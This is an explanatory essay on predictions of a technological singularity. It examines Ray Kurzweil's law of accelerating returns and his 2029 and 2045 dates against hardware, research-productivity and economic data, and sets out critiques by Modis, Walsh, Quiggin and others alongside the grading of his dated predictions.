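# Predictions of an imminent singularity: Ray Kurzweil's record and the objection that AI is treated as a first mover

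## What the singularity is and who has predicted it

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee or follow. The best-known person to predict it is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author. He expects computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. By 2045 he expects people to have merged with machines, which is what he means by the singularity, and multiplied their own intelligence many millions of times over. The first date goes back to his 1999 book and the second to his 2005 book, and he stood by both in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

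Critics object that researchers and writers have been predicting thinking machines within a generation since the 1960s, and the predicted dates have kept passing. They also object that the forecasts treat technology as an agent that drives events by itself, much as a god would, and leave out the people who pay for it, build it and might decide not to. These objections are independent, since a forecaster could be wrong about either the dates or what drives history and still be right about the other.

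Human-level AI is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says what would count. Political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), who study the debate in *Making AI Inevitable*, admit that they have no "overly precise definition" in mind. Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field.

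### Three meanings of one word

People use "singularity" to mean at least three different things. This annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote a short essay in 2007 to distinguish them.

One meaning of "the singularity" is accelerating change. Each technology helps to build the next, so people now see more change in a lifetime than they did 500 years ago. The strong form of this claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

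Another is the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that AI able to design better AI would set off rapid, repeated self-improvement. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *r* further improvements of about the same size. If *r* is 0.5, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which never passes 2, so the process dies out. If *r* stays even slightly above 1, the total keeps growing until it reaches physical limits. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop that needs only better software from one that also needs better chip technology and one that needs both of these and more chip production. Training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory, so an explosion that had to wait for factories would start later and move more slowly.

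Then there is the horizon past which prediction fails. To know where a chess computer will move, Yudkowsky notes, one would have to play as well as it does, and in the same way nobody less intelligent than a superhuman mind could say what it would do. This is the oldest of the three senses as far as the word itself goes. It belongs to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, who explained the name, in a remark that Elon University quotes, by saying that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". (The chess example is weaker than it looks. A spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict who will win.)

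These ideas support each other in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms, which matters for anyone who predicts when future events will happen. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If a forecaster extends that curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and on to 2099, the forecast contradicts the idea of a horizon beyond which nobody should be able to predict. It also contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion, because machines redesigning machines would make progress faster than the old curve predicts.

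*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that human life "will be irreversibly transformed". That sounds like the first meaning, ever faster change, and Yudkowsky puts Kurzweil in that group. But Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing Humanity*, described a more specific transformation, in which "our brain power" is combined with "our computer power" until no distinction remains between the biological and the mechanical. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, finds three ingredients in every careful account (acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence) but two different scenarios. In one, machines become superintelligent on their own, and in the other, people become superintelligent by merging with their technology. Kurzweil predicts the second, and Eden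 blames much of the confusion in the public debate on people who mix the two up.

If machines outthink everybody in 2045 but human brains remain as they are, Kurzweil's forecast will have failed on its own terms. He also describes what happens after the singularity, up to intelligence spreading from Earth and saturating the universe, so he does not treat it as a horizon beyond which prediction is impossible.

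### From coal to thinking machines

The idea is older than the computer. In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) proposed measuring human progress by coal. He estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. That is a 64-fold increase, of which a factor of three or four came from getting more power out of each ton. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the Atlantic, and halving that every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough.

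He admitted that he had no such numbers for earlier centuries. Before 1820, he wrote, "the statistician failed", and theory could "assume what it likes" about the doubling time. So the law rested on some decades of data, extrapolated far in both directions. He saw that growth might stop, writing that if the human mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits. He also expected any American who lived into the year 2000 to know how to control unlimited power.

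In a 1909 essay, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams went further and calculated dates. He divided history into phases and supposed that the length of each phase, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electric phase should last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and the next phase about four. This would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the mechanical phase ran a hundred years longer, to 2000, the electric phase would last 20 years and the next about four and a half, ending around 2025.

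The arithmetic is flawed whatever the starting date, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so counting in months gives an electric phase of five years. Fisher and Severini take Adams to have predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His essay is less definite. He wrote that thought at its limit might enter an indefinitely long stationary period, or might change as completely as water turning to vapor.

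The word "singularity" entered this discussion through John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Writers often quote this as von Neumann's prediction, but it is Ulam's one-sentence summary of an undated conversation. The term comes from mathematics, where a function approaches no value, not even infinity, near an essential singularity. Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* entry on the word, Vinge distinguished von Neumann's idea from his own. For von Neumann, he said,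 technology would simply become so advanced that the situation was unknowable, whereas for him the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than a human being.

Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", a remark included in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas (Muehlhauser, 2012). The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good added that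 the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one by the end of the twentieth century.

Most of Good's argument holds up, but "unquestionably" does not. The definition implies that the machine could design a better machine, but not how much better, how long that would take, or whether the next step would be harder. In the terms of the chain reaction, Good shows that *r* is above zero and assumes that it is above one. A machine that surpasses any one person also might not surpass the whole industry that designs and makes computers, although it could presumably run in many copies.

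Vinge joined the two lines of thought in January 1983, when he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the center of a black hole. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA symposium, develops the idea and lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, computer networks that wake up, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge also gives reasons for thinking that somebody will reach superhuman intelligence, which Fisher and Severini sort into three mechanisms.

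The first mechanism is acceleration. Computer hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, and Vinge largely used that curve to predict that the event would happen between 2005 and 2030. The second is Good's intelligence explosion, to which Vinge adds an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at far higher speeds would open a comparable gap over people. The third is competition. Vinge argues that all advances in automation bring such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that outlawing them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

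Vinge was not certain that the singularity was possible. If single nerve cells compute far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, the machines of 1993 might fall short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion, and hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s without any machine ever waking up. But he argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government were in deadly fear of it. This is an inevitability claim, meaning a claim that a technology will arrive whatever people decide. Vinge's version is odd because people's own decisions, driven by fear of one another, make the outcome inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later took a more cautious position, which Fisher and Severini contrast with Vinge's. He held that radical change is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible, and that neither condition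 is guaranteed.

### Kurzweil's career and books

Kurzweil was an inventor long before he became known for his predictions. Born in New York in 1948, he programmed a computer as a teenager to compose piano music in the style of classical composers, and in 1965 he played one of its pieces on national television. He studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In the 1970s his company developed software that could read printed text in any normal font, and used it in a machine that read books aloud to blind people. The singer Stevie Wonder bought one, and his complaints about synthesizers led Kurzweil to build an electronic keyboard that imitated acoustic instruments. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012 to work on machine learning and language.

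According to *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a 2024 review of his career in The New Republic, Kurzweil began tracking technology trends because an inventor wastes his time on a product if the computing power it needs will not exist when he finishes it. His forecasts appear in four of his books.

- *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) collects essays by leading AI researchers around his own fairly modest predictions, including one that a computer would beat the best human chess players.
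- *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) declares the merger of people and machines inevitable and gives 2029 as the date by which an AI will pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.
- *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) sets the merger in a history of the universe in six epochs, beginning with the first atoms, and adds the date of 2045.
- *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) is mostly a progress report on the earlier forecasts.

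Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology as a whole improves exponentially because each generation of it helps to build the next. Vinge gave Good's intelligence explosion the name "singularity" in print twenty-two years before *The Singularity Is Near*, although The New Republic credits Kurzweil with the name. Kurzweil added the prediction that humans will merge with machines and the curves showing exponential progress, and he brought the idea to a very large readership.

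### Timelines, determinism and first movers

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 is one, and so is Good's guess about the twentieth century. Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 is only partly one, because it also depends on what surgeons, regulators and patients do about connecting brains to computers.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. Adams came close to a pure statement of it when he wrote that a law of acceleration could not be expected to "relax its energy to suit the convenience of man". Vinge fits the label less well, because his argument depends so heavily on rivalry between people. Kurzweil's wording varies, sometimes within a paragraph. In his answer to *What's Your Law?*, a question the online magazine Edge put to scientists and other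 thinkers in 2004, he writes of innovators who try to improve things by multiples, and then of a time when technology "takes full control of its own progression".

Critics have sentences like that last one in mind when they accuse forecasters of treating AI as a first mover. The term comes from philosophy and means a cause that sets other things in motion and is not itself moved. Aristotle argued that if everything in motion is moved by something else, the chain must begin with a mover that nothing moves, and Thomas Aquinas identified that mover with God.

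Business writers also use "first mover" for the first firm to enter a market, and much of the literature on AI follows them. When Fisher and Severini write that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to achieve "first-mover advantage", they mean that companies hurry to reach it before their rivals. Fear of coming second drives these companies, so they are first movers without being unmoved.

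## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, tested against the data

Kurzweil based his dates on the law of accelerating returns and an estimate of how much computing a brain does. He explained both in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). The law is a riskier claim than Moore's law because he expects growth to continue after any single technology reaches its limits.

### From S-curves to an exponential

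Kurzweil argues that people use each generation of tools to build the next one faster. His example, in his answer to Edge, is that engineers designed the first computers on paper, whereas later engineers used computers that filled in many of the details. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on improving it, and Kurzweil argues that this makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. He calls the result double exponential growth.

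Each technology follows an S-curve. It grows nearly exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. But Kurzweil argues that when one method approaches its ceiling, another takes over, so overall growth stays exponential. He later called this "a cascade of S-curves", a phrase Fisher and Severini quote.

Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of the price-performance (computation per second for a fixed sum of money) of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The machines span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the fifth technology. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and to be replaced by three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

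The weak point is the timing, because a chain of new methods produces exponential growth only if they arrive at regular intervals. Suppose each method raises the ceiling tenfold. If a new one arrives every ten years, growth is exponential. If the first takes ten years and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, growth is much slower, roughly proportional to time raised to the power 3.3. If each instead takes half as long as the one before, the ceiling goes to infinity within 20 years. The four past transitions in computing are decent evidence for Kurzweil, but he has no mechanism that would make the fifth arrive on time. The AI chips of 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits, although manufacturers now stack memory in layers.

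Some of Kurzweil's arithmetic also overstates progress. He wrote that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, because the rate doubles every decade. To get that figure, one has to apply the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. The same shortcut produces his claim that 100 years of progress would take only 25 years, where smooth doubling gives 30. A much bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure a year of progress.

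### How Kurzweil gets 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ (20 million billion) calculations per second. The multiplication is right, but counting one signal across one connection as one calculation is a guess, and he grants that other estimates run higher and lower.

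For the trend, he fits a formula to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 2.5 billion for 2000 and reaches one brain late in 2023. It also gives his other dates: one cent buys a brain in 2037, $1,000 buys ten billion brains (his figure for the whole human race) in 2049, and one cent buys that many in 2059. Other passages in the essay fit the formula less well. He writes that personal computers will match a brain by around 2020, and that $1,000 will buy about a thousand brains by 2030, whereas the formula gives 140.

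Kurzweil also derives the shape of the curve from a small model. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to *V*. Then d*W*/d*t* is proportional to *W*, which gives ordinary exponential growth. To get a double exponential, he adds spending on computation, *N*, and assumes that it grows exponentially too. This makes d*W*/d*t* proportional to *N* × *W*, and the solution is a double exponential. (The general formula he prints contains a slip that makes it simplify to an exponential of *t* squared, but the formula fitted to the data has the right form.) The extra acceleration therefore comes from growth in spending, which he assumes rather than derives. If spending stops growing, the model gives only ordinary exponential growth.

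Kurzweil's 2029 date depends on software as well as hardware. He calls sufficient computing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and adds time for software, which he expected researchers to develop mostly by scanning the brain and copying its methods. In *The Singularity Is Near* he allowed until the mid-2020s for good software models of human intelligence, and until the end of the decade for a computer that passes the Turing test. This allowance is an informed guess by someone who had built speech-recognition software, and it is not based on a curve comparable to the one for hardware.

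The date of 2045 depends even more on a chosen threshold. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and annual world spending on computation to rise from more than $10¹¹ to $10¹². Each year's new machines would then perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each, the rounder figure he uses in the book. He did not think this was enough to count as a singularity. He put the date in the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 alone to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, making each year's new machines a billion times as powerful as all human brains together.

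To go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in that time, price-performance would have to double every five or six months. He regarded 10¹⁷ as cautious, so the jump may be smaller than these figures imply. But a reader can accept every curve in the book and still arrive at a different year, either because they think a millionfold gain is already transformative or because they think a billionfold gain in raw computation might transform nothing.

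Kurzweil answers doubts about his brain estimate by saying that even large errors move the dates very little. Under his formula, if the brain does a thousand times more computing than he thinks, the $1,000 brain arrives only eight or nine years later. But this depends on price-performance doubling in less than a year. If it doubles every two and a half years, the same error delays the $1,000 brain by 25 years.

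### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Critics often object that nothing can grow to infinity. Whether this touches Kurzweil depends on the kind of growth he predicts.

An exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve can both start at 1 and initially grow by 5 percent a year. The exponential curve's growth rate stays at 5 percent, so d*x*/d*t* = 0.05*x* and *x* = e^(0.05*t*). The hyperbolic curve's growth rate rises in proportion to *x*, so d*x*/d*t* = 0.05*x*² and *x* = 1/(1 − 0.05*t*). At year 20 the denominator reaches zero and the hyperbolic curve goes to infinity. The exponential curve has reached only about 2.7 by then, and although it will eventually pass any number, it is finite on every date.

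The last column of the table shows an S-curve that starts at 1 percent of its ceiling. Its equation is d*x*/d*t* = 0.05*x*(1 − *x*/100), and the term in parentheses is close to 1 while *x* is small.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 | 2.55 |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 100 | 148 | none | 60 |

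After 20 years, the exponential and the S-curve differ by less than 2 percent, less than the scatter in most technology data. An observer at that point could not tell from the curve's shape whether growth would level off at 100, at 10,000 or not at all.

Kurzweil's double exponential outgrows every ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date. He wrote in 2001 that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Kurzweil considered a true mathematical singularity unlikely, because a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge. The objection that growth cannot become infinite therefore doesn't apply to his prediction. But because his curve, unlike a hyperbola, has no year in which it goes to infinity, Kurzweil had to pick a threshold to arrive at 2045.

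An intelligence explosion might look more like the hyperbola. Ord recounts a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, in which machines do all the research needed to double their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers think twice as fast, the one after that takes half a year, and the total never exceeds four years. Ord objects that every round takes some physical time, for training a model or making a chip. If each round takes at least some minimum time, however short, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so progress can't reach infinity however large each improvement is. Progress could still be faster than any exponential, but Ord expects such a period to end when developers can't shorten the rounds any further.

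### Modis and the search for the ceiling

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Kurzweil's opening chapter plots milestones in the history of the universe, from the big bang to the internet, that arrive at ever shorter intervals. According to Modis, the data came from fourteen lists that he had collected for two articles. One list consisted of his own guesses, and another had come without dates, so he added them himself. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, which was the average of thirteen of the others, and presented all fifteen as independent sources.

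Modis's main objection is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Rabbits in a fenced field, epidemics and sales of a new product all follow S-curves, and he sees no reason for technology to be different. Kurzweil had written that many trends were near the "knee" of the curve, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis correctly replies that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves whenever one rescales the vertical axis. Yet he uses the knee himself to estimate where growth will stop. For world population, American oil and Moore's law, he judges when people would have noticed an explosion, and finds that growth had by then reached between 3 and 28 percent of its ceiling. He concludes that no trend now at its knee can grow even a hundredfold more. For supercomputers in 2045, this gives a ceiling below 10²⁵ calculations per second, while Kurzweil forecast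 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

If observers can place the knee of the curve wherever they like, they can also place the ceiling wherever they like, because it is always a fixed distance above the knee.

Kurzweil agreed that his curves must eventually level off, but answered that the physical limits on computation are too far away for anyone to approach this century, and that new S-curves will replace old ones until then. Modis replies in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) that a cascade of small S-curves fits inside a larger S-curve, which also saturates. He also argues in *There will be no singularity* (Modis, 2011) that a slow period separates each S-curve from the next. Both replies are plausible, but neither establishes how high the large curve goes, and the table above shows why that height cannot be determined from the curve's early part.

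Modis's own forecasts show how hard it is to estimate a ceiling from data. In the 2012 chapter he wrote that the internet rush was over. He said that use had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 percent of the population, and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected it to climb from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years. By 2022, about two-thirds of all people were online, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Excluding Americans and Europeans, the share was still above 60 percent, nearly double his ceiling. American use had passed 90 percent. Modis had allowed that use in Africa, China and India would eventually go much higher, once they had the infrastructure, so he was wrong mainly about the timing.

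His other predicted ceilings have held up little better. He expected transistors per chip to increase at most eightfold before Moore's law ended, but the largest chips from Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, went from 7 billion transistors in 2012 to 80 billion in 2022. His main example of a process nearing exhaustion was American oil production. Fracking then started a new S-curve, much as Kurzweil would have predicted, and annual output passed its 1970 peak in 2018.

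Modis has made a stronger case against exponential growth than for his own S-curve. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he points out that exponential growth implied new cosmic milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he sees none. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology. This test depends on who decides what counts as a milestone on a par with the first cells or the internet, and here that is Modis, who also made the forecast.

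### Walsh's six arguments, ten years on

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted there would be a runaway in which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence grows exponentially. He gave six reasons, some of which have held up much better than others.

One of the arguments Walsh considered strongest was that being good at a task is not the same as being good at improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning had produced excellent speech recognition, he wrote, but the learning algorithms "have not improved themselves", and every advance in them had come from human effort. The distinction is still sound, but it is no longer a barrier, because developers now use AI to improve learning algorithms. Ord lists systems that have found better training algorithms and faster ways to multiply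 matrices, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

Walsh's argument about a fast-thinking dog is also much weaker now. He argued that faster chips need not make machines smarter, just as a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is true of a machine running a fixed program, but developers also use computing power for training, and larger models trained on more data have acquired skills that their smaller predecessors lacked. Walsh noted that the gains of 2016 came largely from bigger networks, but he did not conclude that more computing power could make machines more capable.

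Walsh also objected that human intelligence is nothing special, so there is no reason for a runaway to begin when machines reach it. He is right about intelligence in general, but people who expect a runaway can name a more specific threshold, when AI does the work of AI researchers. That threshold matters because the number of researchers then depends on the number of chips.

Two of Walsh's arguments concern absolute limits. Physics constrains any thinking machine, and no increase in speed will solve a mathematically undecidable problem. But the same limits apply to people, and Walsh gives no reason to think they lie just above human ability. He acknowledges this about the physical limits.

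The remaining argument, diminishing returns, matters most for Kurzweil. Walsh's example has the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's chain reaction with an *r* of 0.5, so AI could keep improving forever and still level off. Walsh also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that science gets harder the deeper it goes and called this a "complexity brake". Ten years of AI progress have not settled whether returns are diminishing, because the relevant measure is progress per unit of effort, and spending rose steeply over the same years.

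### Computing and research since 1999

The plainest test of the law is Kurzweil's forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Elsewhere the book gives the price as $4,000, but the forecast fails at either price. The table compares this forecast and his 2001 formula with two popular Nvidia graphics cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, on sale in 2019, and the RTX 5090, from 2025. It uses Nvidia's published specifications and list prices, adjusted for inflation. It counts only the card, not the rest of the computer, which favors Kurzweil.

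| Calculations per second for $1,000 in 1999 money | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | |
| Formula of 2001 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Graphics card, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Graphics card, low-precision arithmetic for AI | 2 × 10¹⁴ (16-bit) | 2 × 10¹⁵ (4-bit) |

In ordinary arithmetic, the 2019 card fell short of the 1999 forecast by a factor of about a thousand. The low-precision row is arguably a fairer test, since Kurzweil said in 2001 that imitating neurons would need only a less demanding kind of calculation. On that measure, the card missed the 1999 forecast by a factor of more than a hundred but came within a factor of four of the 2001 formula. By 2025 the gap to the formula had widened to about thirtyfold. Much of the gain since 2019 also came from using fewer bits per number, which designers cannot repeat many times because a number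 needs at least one bit.

Growth has been exponential but has not accelerated. Between these two cards, performance per dollar in ordinary arithmetic doubled every 2.7 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, found a doubling time of about two and a half years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. The doubling time was about a year when Kurzweil wrote the essay, and by his formula it should have fallen to about eleven months, but it has lengthened instead.

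This is a serious problem for the 2045 date. At one doubling every two and a half years, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until after 2110. It affects the 2029 date much less, because human-level AI would not have to run on a $1,000 machine. Companies could run it in data centers and sell access. Kurzweil's forecast for large machines was also closer. He expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010, and in 2013 China's Tianhe-2 became the first to exceed 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second on the standard benchmark. Governments and companies can spend more when they want more computation than the price trend provides.

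*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research productivity by dividing the growth rate of various technologies by the number of people working on them. It finds that although Moore's law held steady, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halves about every 13 years.

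Kurzweil could say that his law includes this, since growing resources are one of its two feedback loops. But in the other loop, better tools make the next step easier, which should raise output per researcher, and it fell instead. Either the tools helped less than he thought, or the problems got harder faster than the tools improved.

This might change if machines replace the researchers. Economists often write the growth of technology *A* as proportional to *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β), where *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, any β above zero keeps growth below exponential. But if AI does the research and *A* is the efficiency of the software, research labor is proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes d*A*/d*t* proportional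 to *A*^(1+λ−β). Growth is then hyperbolic if λ is larger than β. The decline that Bloom and colleagues measured therefore does not rule out an explosion, because the researchers were human and their number did not depend on the technology. Ord cautions that the equation models cheaper AI labor, not more intelligent AI, and that it ignores the time each round of improvement takes.

### Cheap computing and economic growth

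A singularity should also be visible in the economy. Some long-run evidence supports acceleration. Ord summarizes 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the human population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic pattern. But world population growth has slowed since the 1960s. The economist William Nordhaus reasoned in 2015 that productivity would have to climb before any singularity, and he found that it had long been sluggish, as *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon* (2018) reports. In November 2026 the economist Justin Wolfers was "still waiting for AI's productivity boom" in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (2026). American growth runs at about 2 percent a year, as it did in 2013, the year in which Modis expected it to begin a long decline.

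In *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), posted on the blog Crooked Timber, the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that technological change outside computing and communications had slowed to a crawl. He noted that his copy of Kurzweil's 2005 book had taken six weeks to reach him by sea, as it would have in his great-grandfather's time. His argument would explain how computing can improve so fast while the economy does not, and it is a problem for Kurzweil's law, which covers all technology. Quiggin reprinted the review in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) because he thought it already contained the analysis that current debates need.

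His main argument concerns the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly buyers respond to its price. Suppose the price halves. If people then buy three times as much, elasticity is above one, so they spend 50 percent more on computing and its share of the economy rises. If they buy only one and a half times as much, elasticity is below one, so they spend 25 percent less and the share shrinks, even though computers have improved.

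Over many halvings, the two cases lead to very different economies. If the elasticity is above one, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, and overall growth rises toward the rate at which computing improves. If it is below one, computing becomes almost free, and growth depends on everything that computers cannot speed up, such as nursing or construction. Steady growth of about 3 percent, as in the decades before 2005, requires an elasticity very close to one, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above one.

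Quiggin applied this to the AI boom in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). He writes that AI will take over the economy if "super-intelligent agents become a reality". Otherwise, it will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, but change most others little, and investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centers. He finds the second outcome a little more plausible at present but says nobody can be sure.

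Economists who expect an explosion would answer that AI differs from earlier computing because it can replace the workers who limit growth. Trammell and Korinek's review of the theory concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, since machines could then build more machines. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the automation of research. The model has a technological loop, in which progress in one field speeds up research in others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation spreads fast enough.

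This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Quiggin has shown explosive growth to be impossible, though he does not claim that. It is weaker as a forecast because the result depends on that last condition. Even the 5 percent in other sectors would have to come from firms that reorganize their research around AI.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and show that a textbook growth model with ordinary-looking numbers can produce an economic explosion too. They argue that for this to happen in reality, AI would have to quickly automate work across the whole economy, and also automate research. People would have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, which is close to Quiggin's condition about elasticity. Firms would need buyers and would have to invest, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not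 destroy too much of the value. Moll and Imas doubt that all these conditions will hold within 10 to 15 years. They consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, which would still double incomes in about 15 years.

They have also publicly bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would still win if growth reached 14 percent, about three times their own baseline.

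## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have been graded

Besides his long-range curves, Kurzweil has published hundreds of short predictions about life in particular years. Many of them appear in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil and others have since graded the predictions for 2009 and 2019, and their results range from 7 to 94 percent correct.

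Kurzweil gave himself the high scores. He announced one early in 2010 and later replaced it with the result of a 148-page report, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 for *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He repeated the exercise for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (Armstrong, 2020). The lowest score comes from Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists on his blog in 2022.

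In the table, "right" includes statements that the graders called "essentially correct" or "weakly true".

| Grading | Statements | Graders | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 about 2009 | Kurzweil | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 about 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | 9 volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
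| Armstrong, 2013 | 171 about 2009 | volunteers on the website Youtopia | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 65% |
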